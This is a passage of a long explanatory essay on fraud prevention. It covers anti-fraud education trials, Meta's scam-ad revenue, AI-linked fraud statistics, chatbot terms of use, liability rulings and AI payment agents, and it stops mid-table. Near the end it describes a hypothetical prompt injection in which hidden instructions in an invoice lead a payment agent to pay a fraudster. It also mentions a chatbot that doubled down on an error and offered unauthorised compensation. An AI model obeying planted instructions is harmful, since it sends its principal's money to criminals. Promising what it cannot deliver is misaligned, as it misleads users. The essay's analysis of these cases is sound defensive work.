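People can learn to recognise a dishonest sales pitch, at least for a while. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment with 1,976 American adults from a nationally representative panel. A third watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, a third read the same material as text, and a third got nothing. The lesson covered five techniques: promises of enormous returns, claims of expertise, claims that everybody else is buying, false urgency, and small gifts that make people feel obliged.

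Participants then read two fraudulent investment offers, adapted from real ones, and a genuine offer from a brokerage firm. They rated how likely they would be to invest on a scale from 1 to 10. Three months later, half of those who had taken the lesson received it again in the other format. Everyone rated another set of offers after six months.

| Average willingness to invest (1 to 10) | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers |
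|---|---|---|
| Straight away, no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Straight away, after text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Straight away, after video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Six months later, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months later, one lesson | 5.6 to 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Six months later, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The lesson initially cut interest in the frauds by about 40 percent and interest in the genuine offer by much less, so people had learned to tell the offers apart and had not simply become afraid of investing. Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had vanished. Among people who also got a reminder, interest in the frauds was still 9.5 percent lower than among people who had received nothing. In the summary of the journal version, Burke and colleagues (2022) write that the effects last at least three months "if, and only if" people get a reminder.

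At six months, almost all the benefit went to people who already knew more. The lesson and reminder had little measurable effect on the third of participants with the lowest financial literacy. Those who scored lowest in reasoning and vocabulary tests did worse after the text alone, and judged a loss on the fraudulent offers less likely than similar people who had read nothing. Burke and colleagues note that better-informed people invest more and so may attract more investment fraud. Still, a campaign that relies on leaflets could miss the people its organisers worry about most.

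This is good evidence for short fraud lessons, because the researchers chose participants at random and registered their design in advance. But the study measured what people said they would do with imaginary money, without daily calls from a salesperson. Even after the reminder, participants liked the fraudulent offers better than the genuine ones. Two of the four researchers worked for the foundation that financed the study. That foundation belongs to the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, which also runs investor education.

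### Phishing tests on 19,500 hospital staff

Employers have gone further than any public campaign, since they can require staff to take a course and then test them with fake phishing emails. In 2023, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, for *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The hospital system sent staff ten different fake phishing emails over eight months. Those who clicked a link saw a training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw an error message.

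Trained staff failed the phishing tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, which in a hospital with 1,000 employees means 17 fewer clicks on an average phishing email. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 percent of the control group clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on one about holiday policy, as did between 30 and 32 percent of the trained groups. A criminal may need only one employee to click. Staff who had recently finished the hospital's compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it almost a year before.

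The training had little chance to work, because only people who clicked saw it, and more than half the time they left the page within ten seconds. They completed 24 percent of the sessions. Staff who finished an interactive version, with questions to answer, were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test, though people who finish such an exercise may be more careful to begin with. Staff who completed several pages of plain text were more likely to fail later tests.

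An earlier trial was more discouraging. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training did not help and could make people more likely to fall for phishing. According to Ho and colleagues, a later and smaller study by Lain found modest improvement, but people who only received an email warning about the consequences of future failures improved just as much. Perhaps the useful part of training is the reminder that phishing exists, which would also fit Burke's result.

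Lain's first trial did find that vigilant employees were useful when they could report suspicious messages. The company detected new phishing campaigns quickly, and employees kept reporting over long periods. The security team could act on one employee's report to protect the other 13,999.

Household scams give people more chances to remember a warning than workplace phishing does, because sending $9,400 takes more deliberate steps than clicking on a link. But banks cannot make customers attend a course, and a public campaign reaches people who are less attentive than employees who are required to take training. Ho and colleagues mention that their own university urges employees to "Be a Human Firewall", though employees who let through 30 percent of a certain attack are not a reliable firewall.

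### One scam from the advert to the cash-out

In this invented case, a single fraud passes through many companies. Martin, a 58-year-old electrician, sees a Facebook advert in which a well-known television presenter recommends a trading platform. Criminals made the video with AI. Martin leaves his phone number, and an "adviser" contacts him on a messaging app. He pays $2,000 into the platform, and its website shows his balance rising to $2,900. Then he transfers $30,000 from his bank to an account at another bank. The criminals turn the money into cryptocurrency within an hour and send it abroad.

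| Step | Who could stop it | How | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals make the video | AI video company | Refuse to imitate real people without consent | The company, and honest users it refuses by mistake |
| The advert appears | Social media platform | Verify advertisers and ban likely frauds | The platform, which loses revenue, and honest advertisers it blocks |
| The "adviser" makes contact | Messaging company | Remove suspect accounts and warn about new contacts | The company |
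| The fake website shows a profit | Web host or browser maker | Take the site down or block it | The host or browser maker |
| Martin sends $30,000 | Martin's bank | Hold the payment and ring him | The bank, and customers whose honest payments it delays |
| The money arrives | Receiving bank | Check new accounts and freeze unusual deposits | The receiving bank |
| The money becomes cryptocurrency | Cryptocurrency exchange | Check identities and delay withdrawals | The exchange and its customers |

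Martin could also have stopped the fraud himself by ignoring the advert, doubting the adviser or refusing to pay. Protecting himself this way would take only time, but he would have to do it with every advert he sees. The scam succeeds only if every company in the table lets it through, so none of them needs a perfect control.

Messaging companies have started to warn users at the moment of contact. Meta says that Messenger can now detect signs of a common scam in a chat with a new contact and offer to have an AI system review the messages. This warning would reach Martin at a better time than a poster, though he would still have to heed it. Burke's experiment suggests that timing matters, since its lesson worked well for a few minutes.

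### What Meta earned from scam adverts

In November 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on Meta's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the reporting, which later won a Pulitzer Prize. Late in 2024 Meta had projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods. A narrower estimate put annual income from adverts with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion. Meta's staff thought its platforms showed users 15 billion such adverts a day.

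Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud, according to the documents. Below that level, it charged suspects more for their adverts. Suppose the software gives each of 100 advertisers a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, and its estimates are accurate, so 90 are criminals and ten are honest. Meta's policy would ban none of them. Banning all 100 would remove the 90 criminals, but it would also wrong ten honest businesses and lose Meta the revenue from all 100. Concern for the honest businesses is reasonable, but Meta also had a financial reason not to ban the advertisers.

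According to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, about $135 million. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk, according to another document. If the limit was firm, the team could have given up at most about 4 percent of that income. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less than it earned from these adverts. According to one document, its leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent.

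Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view". Stone called the 10 percent figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected one. Stone said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that Meta did not have a policy of acting only when forced. According to Stone, charging suspected scammers higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue, and users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

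That last figure is hard to interpret, because people may stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. Horwitz describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose Facebook account was taken over by criminals to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She warned her friends, and by her count Meta received more than 100 reports. The account was still up about a month later, when a former colleague rang to say he had lost C$40,000. By the time Meta took it down, at least four others had lost money. The recruiter and the people who reported the account had done what awareness campaigns recommend, but it helped little because Meta did not act on the reports in time.

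In December 2025 Horwitz and Engen Tham reported on what amounts to a test of enforcement at Meta. The company's advertising sales in China, where companies buy adverts aimed at foreigners, exceeded $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that 19 percent came from scams, gambling and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of that year. Meta then asked the team to pause and disbanded it, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

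The share covers more than scams, and there was no comparison group. But a change at one company halved the banned adverts within months, and much of the problem came back when the effort stopped. No awareness campaign has had a comparable result. The documents do not show that Meta pays for awareness campaigns to avoid rules, which the strongest version of the charge about hidden causes would require.

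A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 percent of payment scams in 2023, more than double all other social platforms combined. This is probably a share of cases, not of losses as Reuters describes it, since all online platforms together account for only about 30 percent of losses by value. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. According to the documents, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was investigating Meta's adverts for financial scams.

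### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to count AI-related fraud separately. The bureau received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Those losses were about 4 percent of all losses reported to the bureau and averaged about $40,000 per complaint. Older adults lost $352 million of the total, AARP reports. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, the FBI could link $632 million to AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

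These numbers depend on what victims notice. Ruth knew about the clone only because her daughter had been at work all day. A man who spent four months writing to a fake girlfriend cannot know whether a chatbot wrote the replies, so his complaint would probably not mention AI. The FBI accepts that its count may be too low. Some complaints could inflate it, for instance if a victim blames AI for a call that a good mimic made. But the experiments on cloned voices suggest that people who aren't looking for AI more often miss it than imagine it.

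British figures have the same weakness. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the London security institute RUSI, quotes a 370 percent rise in 2025–26 in fraud reports that identify AI as an enabler. From the percentage alone, readers can't tell whether reports rose from 100 to 470 or from 1,000 to 4,700. Part of the rise may also reflect greater awareness of deepfakes, since victims who know about them are more likely to mention one.

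The general totals are uncertain too. Adding the FBI's total of almost $21 billion for 2025 to the $15.9 billion that Americans reported to the Federal Trade Commission would count some losses twice, because some victims tell both agencies. In Britain, criminals stole nearly £1.3 billion in more than 4 million cases that year, according to Take Five to Stop Fraud's *2025 figures from the UK Finance Fraud Report*, including both thefts from accounts and payments that victims made themselves. So AI probably plays a part in much more than 4 percent of American losses, but no published figure shows how much more.

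Even a perfect count of AI fraud would be a poor measure of how much money AI has cost people. It would include both the call to Ruth, which depended on imitating her daughter's voice, and scams that might have succeeded without AI, such as those where the scammer only used a chatbot to fix his spelling.

### What campaigns can do that rules cannot

Organisers can change a campaign within days. Any bank could post the Never Ever material the morning it arrived. Britain, by contrast, took more than five years to move from a voluntary refund code to a compulsory one. During those years people still needed to know that the police never ask anyone to buy gift cards.

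Campaigns also address fraud that refund rules don't cover, such as payments from British accounts to foreign ones and most payments that American victims make themselves. Americans filed more than a million reports of impostor scams with the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Cash and gift cards are very hard to recover, so a person's own caution may be the last protection against losing them.

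In OpenAI's *Event Recap*, one of its investigators argues that letting people check whether something is a scam will prevent far more harm than banning scammers from its products, though the company can do both. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* reports that its users make about 15 million such checks a month, and that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can examine the actual message just before somebody pays. But the ratio doesn't measure harm prevented against harm done, because one criminal could use ChatGPT once to write a message and send it to 50,000 people, while each check protects one person. OpenAI also gave no figure for how often the answers are right. Only 16 percent of older Americans had used AI to spot a scam, against 36 percent of all adults.

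The trials suggest ways to improve campaigns. Organisers should repeat them, since the effect of a single lesson fades within six months and the Never Ever campaign ran for twelve days. They should use video for people who struggle with text. They should also teach simple rules about requests, such as ringing back, and drop the advice about blinking. Measuring losses among people who saw the material would be more informative than tracking clicks and shares.

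General warnings that scams exist may add little by now. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 98 percent of Americans suspected that scammers had targeted them, and three in ten said they had lost money or information, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026). Targeted warnings are more useful. After Simon, the widower, lost $800,000, another scammer offered to help him recover the money for a fee. Police or banks could warn everyone who reports a fraud about that trick. Burke and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which phone calls to past victims made them more resistant to a fraudulent pitch two to four weeks later.

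The FBI also looks for people whom criminals are still deceiving. Since 2024, Operation Level Up has told more than 8,000 people that they were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes, and HSToday reports that it has reduced losses by more than $500 million. That would be about $62,500 per person, though the estimate depends on guesses about how much more they would have sent. Because investigators had already identified the fraud, the victims did not have to spot it themselves.

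## Warnings that AI can make mistakes

AI companies warn users about mistakes their own products make, whereas banks' scam leaflets warn customers about fraud by other people. The line near ChatGPT's text box reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", as quoted in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025). The terms of service, which few people read, largely settle who pays when a mistake does harm.

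### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect in October 2025. They cover ordinary users of ChatGPT and Claude, though OpenAI has separate terms for most of Europe.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to check | Users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" | Users should not rely on answers "without independently confirming their accuracy" |
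| Most the company will pay | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
| Examples of uses that break the terms | Important decisions about a person, such as on credit, jobs, housing or medical care | Trading securities, or giving or getting advice on financial products |
| Legal claims by other people | Businesses must cover OpenAI's costs | All users must cover Anthropic's costs |

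Suppose that Martin, the electrician who lost $30,000 to a fake trading platform, asks a chatbot how long he has to claim a tax refund for the loss. It gives him a deadline that is a year too late, and he misses a $6,000 refund. If he had a free account with OpenAI or Anthropic, the company's terms would limit what he could recover to $100. If he had paid $20 a month for a year, the limit would be $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. He might get less, because OpenAI excludes indirect losses and Anthropic excludes damages of every kind. Under both companies' terms, these limits apply only as far as the law allows.

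Whether this shifts risk onto Martin depends on what he would have done without the chatbot. An accountant who gave him the wrong date might have had to compensate him. If he would have trusted an old forum post instead, he would have borne the loss anyway. The terms move a loss onto users mainly when a chatbot replaces somebody who could be held responsible for the advice.

Rules on use can also put a user who is harmed in breach of contract. A worker who asks Claude whether to move her pension savings into bonds, and acts on the answer, has broken Anthropic's terms. Anthropic gives the legal reason that it is not a registered investment adviser. The Department of Labor drew the same line between education and advice for employers in 1996. OpenAI's rule on decisions about people is easier to defend, since it protects the job applicant or tenant whom a careless user might reject because of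 a false answer.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two people checked each set, as it stood on 6 November 2025, against 59 questions. None of the companies promised accuracy, even to paying customers. All six made users responsible for the system's output, and none explained how users could meet that responsibility. Users can reword their questions, but the company chose the training data and wrote the hidden instructions added to every question.

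Pandit and colleagues think such terms may be unfair under European consumer law, which restricts contracts heavily weighted against the consumer. They studied what companies wrote, but not how often companies have relied on those terms to refuse claims.

### What it would cost to check everything

An example with invented numbers shows how much time a user would need to follow the notice fully. She gets 20 answers a day, one answer in 50 is wrong, and a check takes five minutes and always finds the error. Checking every answer takes her 100 minutes a day. She gets a wrong answer every two and a half days on average, so she spends 250 minutes for each error she catches. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $125.

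The burden per error grows as the system improves. The table keeps the 20 answers and five-minute checks and changes only the error rate.

| Wrong answers | Time between errors | Checking time per error caught | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Half a day | 50 minutes | $25 |
| 1 in 50 | 2.5 days | 4 hours 10 minutes | $125 |
| 1 in 500 | 25 days | About 42 hours | $1,250 |

An answer is worth checking if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss an error would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. Here a check takes five minutes and costs $2.50. If one answer in 50 is wrong, a film's release date is not worth checking, but Martin's tax deadline plainly was, because a 2 percent chance of losing $6,000 is an expected loss of $120. The notice's advice to check "important info" therefore makes sense, and Martin should have followed it.

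But Martin would need to know roughly how often the system gets such questions wrong, and the notice does not give a rate. He therefore cannot tell whether the first or the last row of the table applies to him, and after a few hundred correct answers he will probably assume the last.

The company can do some of this work much more cheaply. A million users like the one above would get 20 million answers a day. If the company reduced errors from one in 50 answers to one in 100, it would prevent 200,000 wrong answers a day, which users would have to spend more than 800,000 hours a day to catch by hand. Under the least-cost avoider theory, the company would have the duty to make that improvement unless it were extraordinarily expensive.

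Real error rates depend on the task. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, for the New York Times. With Google's Gemini 3 model, 91 percent of the answers were correct, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). At that rate, a user who spent five minutes checking each answer would find one error every 56 minutes on average. Oumi also found that the pages Google linked to did not support 56 percent of the correct answers, so a user who followed the links would often be unable to confirm a correct answer.

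Maitra and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45 percent of the time. That figure is not comparable with Oumi's, because a news summary can go wrong in more ways than a short factual answer.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Short, general notices have the least evidence behind them of any kind of warning. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) compared 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, medical students using ChatGPT to help with diagnoses took its advice about as much whether or not they saw a warning that it can make mistakes.

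Telling people where a system fails seems to work better than a general warning. In another of the 18 studies, people found more of an AI system's errors when they had a description of the kinds of cases it tended to get wrong, and this held across three tasks. Such a description helps a user decide which answers to spend five minutes checking.

Links to sources also help, because they make answers quicker to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. The researchers wrote the system's answers in advance to control which were wrong. When the answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong ones and somewhat more on the right ones. Explanations made people rely more on both. A fluent explanation can make a false answer seem complete without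 making it easier to check.

A longer warning can lower trust without improving judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line notice or a series of cards about the risks of using chatbots for health questions. Each card described a risk and showed a conversation in which it occurred. Everyone then read the same five chatbot exchanges on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

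| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | One-line notice | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust fell more when the cards dealt specifically with health. Explaining why the errors happen had no clear extra effect. The difference in how confident people felt about judging when a chatbot was suitable was small enough to be chance.

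Before seeing any risk information, people who understood chatbots less trusted them more, and the cards reduced that gap. After seeing the cards, people who did better on a test of AI literacy became more confident about when to use a chatbot, while those who did worse mainly lost trust. The test had only two questions, so it was a crude measure. Burke and colleagues similarly found that the benefits of lessons on investment fraud lasted longer for people who already knew more.

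Zhou and colleagues recorded opinions a few minutes after the warning and did not observe whether anyone checked an answer. They had no group without a notice, so their experiment cannot show whether the usual warning has any effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers did not work, but its 52 respondents were mostly young, well educated and used to technology, and they rated their own reactions.

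Companies know more about how often people check. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* analysed conversations with Claude from January 2026, nearly 10,000 of them according to The Decoder's *Polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*. In about one in eight, Claude produced a finished item such as a document or code. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts. They may have checked some of the documents later, outside the chat, where Anthropic could not see. Still, the finished work tends to come from the more complex tasks, on which Claude struggles most.

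Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* reports on a survey of 129 people on the company's training platform. The obstacle they named most often in judging Claude's work was their own lack of expertise in the subject, and they usually checked an answer by comparing it with something outside the chat. People who sign up for training are probably keener to check than most. If they struggle, someone who turned to a chatbot because she could not afford a lawyer is unlikely to do better.

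### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who must answer for an automated system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

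One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automated flight had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots, although engineers had designed the system to return control to the crew at one of the hardest moments to take it.

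Something similar could happen in a hospital. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, medical users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must "always verify" its information and not rely mainly on it. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 40 AI summaries of patient records a day, and comparing each with the full record takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take her ten hours. If she signs off a summary that omits an allergy, she has failed to verify it, even though her managers set a workload that made verification impossible. The experiments on workers with AI teammates suggest that people would be quick to blame her.

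It is fair to require people to check an AI's output when they have the time, skill and means, as lawyers usually do. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. Courts in several countries have since punished lawyers for similar filings. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges treat these as failures of professional checking, not as excusable errors by a tool.

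Looking up a case in a legal database takes perhaps two minutes, so checking a brief with 15 citations takes about half an hour. The client is paying for that work and cannot easily do it herself. Maitra and colleagues generally object to blaming users, but they agree that courts have rightly penalised lawyers who did not check their citations.

### What courts have made companies answer for

Customers are in a weaker position than lawyers. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it answered that he could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. He applied after his flight, and the airline refused because it did not allow applications after travel. The airline admitted that the answer was "misleading" but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the correct policy, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It also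 argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small extension of existing law on automated tools. Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible* reports that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check its chatbot's facts. Moffatt received C$650.88 plus interest and fees. Air Canada wrote the fare policy, so it could check the chatbot's answers against it once, with less effort than thousands of grieving customers checking separately.

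That reasoning is harder to apply to a system that answers questions about everything, but a court in Munich partly applied it on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews had associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the linked pages contained these claims. Google argued that users could look at the sources and knew "that information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted".

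The court held Google directly liable and issued a temporary injunction. It reasoned that an overview is Google's own statement, unlike a list of links to what other people have written. It also noted that Google's defence conflicted with the purpose of the product, since a summary would lose much of its value if everybody regarded it as unreliable. The Munich ruling is not final, and Google has said it will appeal, according to the magazine Security Management. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites related decisions by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different German laws. The Hamm case can go to Germany's highest civil court.

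Vetrugno also notes that the overview carried no visible warning that it might be unreliable. A company that displays a prominent warning could therefore argue that its case is different, and that argument has succeeded elsewhere. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights, and the summary included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, partly because he had seen repeated warnings. According to ABA Journal, she added that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake.

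The law professor Eric Goldman (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, this kind of lawsuit is pointless. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will remain effective, because as people come to trust AI more, it gets harder to argue that a reasonable reader would not believe its output.

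A Chinese court has also given weight to warnings. A chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot repeated the error and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued for the money. Cai explains in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 commentary, that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because a program cannot make a binding promise for its provider. The court also found the provider not at fault, given its warnings and its safeguards against invented answers.

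These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The journalist and the student both knew that the answers were false, and neither Walters nor the student could show any real harm. Moffatt lost money because he believed the answer. The Munich publishers faced a different problem because they were not the users. When a chatbot defames someone in an answer to another person, she has not accepted its terms or seen its warning, and she cannot protect herself by checking an answer she never sees.

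Companies have also relied on their terms in cases about physical harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI for negligence and product liability. In its court filing that November, OpenAI attributed the death to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. It cited its rules on use by minors and on getting around safety measures, as well as the clause on not relying on answers as a sole source of truth. A rule against such use is sensible, but a company that can foresee a distressed teenager breaking it can also design for that, so having the rule does not settle whether the company did enough.

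In *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter to the journal *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience*, the psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla (2026) objects to AI literacy itself as an answer to harm of this kind. The letter responds to *You're Not Crazy*, a report on a 26-year-old woman who developed delusions while using a chatbot. The report suggested better AI literacy as one way to prevent such cases, alongside regulation and safer products, but it also said that the patient already had "a firm understanding" of how the technology works. Jutla argues that companies design and market chatbots to seem intelligent, and compares them with the gambling industry, which steered research towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices. One patient cannot show that education never helps, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, cautions that such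 reports cannot establish that a chatbot caused or worsened a psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's vulnerability combines with features of chatbots such as their tendency to flatter, and propose remedies for clinicians, designers and regulators.

### Why some checking has to remain

Maitra and colleagues argue more broadly against putting the burden on users. Companies build systems that sound confident, then add a small notice and leave users to find out when that confidence is misplaced. When something goes wrong, people accuse the user of laziness or dishonesty. Maitra and colleagues argue that this distracts from the political question of what companies may sell, though the evidence is still indirect. They want compensation for people harmed by AI, withdrawal of unsafe products, better design and new laws,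 but say users still bear some responsibility.

The paper's strongest point is about the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI controls the tone of ChatGPT's answers as well as the wording of the warning, so it could make doubtful answers sound doubtful.

The main reply is that no general-purpose tool can be free of errors, and that simply removing the notice would not make anyone safer. Cai writes that language models predict probable words and do not verify facts. A company also cannot tell whether a question about aspirin comes from someone doing a crossword or someone with a bleeding ulcer, but the user can. Users would need to take care even with a very accurate model, because mistakes also arise in the conversation. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, members of the public used leading AI models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about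 it. They did no better than people using their ordinary resources, although the models did well when researchers tested them alone.

This reply shows that users must do some checking, but not that they should bear the whole loss when they don't. Drivers have to watch the road, but carmakers still pay for faulty brakes. Companies could pay for errors they had an affordable way to prevent, such as a link to a source that does not support the answer, and users could bear the cost of errors that companies could not reasonably have prevented.

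Suppose a free AI service answers a million tax questions a month, 2 percent of the answers are wrong, and a tenth of those cost the user $500. Users lose $1 million a month, or $1 per answer. A company that had to refund these losses in full would probably charge for tax questions or stop answering them, and people who cannot afford an accountant would lose a free service that is right 98 percent of the time. Some of them would pay a dollar for a guaranteed answer, while others would prefer a free one and check it when the stakes were high. They could choose sensibly if the company published its error rate for tax questions.

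## When the AI assistant is deceived instead of the customer

A chatbot can also pass a fraudster's deception on to customers. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought it, and the brand's own website closed. Fraudsters set up copycat shops to catch customers still looking for the original site. In June, according to RUSI, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found some of these shops in ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions.

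The usual advice, to go to the company's real website, was little use because that website no longer existed. But the shopper still saw the copycat shop and decided whether to pay. She might have noticed an odd web address, so a lesson in spotting scams could have helped her a little.

Such a lesson cannot help someone who has also left the payment to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as buying or paying with little step-by-step approval. In a hypothetical example from RUSI, a very small business uses an agent to pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, a technique called prompt injection. The agent follows the instructions and pays the criminal. The owner has clicked no bad link and approved nothing, and she may never have opened the invoice.

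She could have prevented the loss earlier, when she set up the agent, by letting it pay only suppliers whose bank details she had already checked. That precaution is worth teaching, but most consumers don't know what agents are, according to the Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali, quoted in *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. Use is growing from a low base. The British department store John Lewis said AI agents accounted for 2.5 percent of searches, up from 0.3 percent a year earlier.

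### Two British refund routes, and a gap between them

Suppose the false invoice was for £900. British law offers the owner two ways to get the money back.

One route is the refund that banks owe when a customer did not authorise a payment, but a customer whose AI agent is deceived may not get it. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 make authorisation depend on the payer's consent, and she can give that consent in advance without approving each payment. Her bank can argue that she did so when she told the agent to settle invoices. She can answer that she agreed to pay her suppliers, not a stranger who had slipped an instruction into a document. RUSI contrasts permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details with a wider discretion to choose who gets paid. The rules do not make clear which of these a customer consents to when she sets up an agent.

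The other route is the compulsory refund for APP fraud, which covers very small businesses as well as consumers. It applies when a fraudster uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to the wrong person. The rules do not address cases where the fraudster deceives the customer's AI assistant instead.

The owner has a decent argument on this second point. If a bookkeeper had read a forged invoice and paid it, the business would probably have had a claim, even though the fraudster never dealt with the owner. A regulator could decide that an agent should be treated like the bookkeeper. Until one does, she might get back the full £900 as an unauthorised payment, or at least £800 under the APP rule after the excess. She might also get nothing, if her bank persuades an ombudsman or court that the payment was authorised but involved too little human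 decision for the APP rule to apply.

### Giving someone else your password in America

Regulation E, an older American rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, may decide such cases. It caps a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer at $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. The cap rises to $500 if she reports it within 60 days, and after that there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

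The exception concerns an access device, the law's term for a card, code or other way into the account, such as a username and password. If a customer gives hers to another person who then goes beyond what she allowed, the cap may not protect her. She regains protection for later transfers once she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The exception also does not apply when someone gets the password through fraud or robbery.

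The table applies these rules to $900 leaving the account of Ruth, the retired school secretary.

| What happened | Ruth's loss if she reports it within two days |
|---|---|
| A thief steals her password and takes the money | $50 at most |
| A criminal tricks her into revealing her password, then takes the money | $50 at most |
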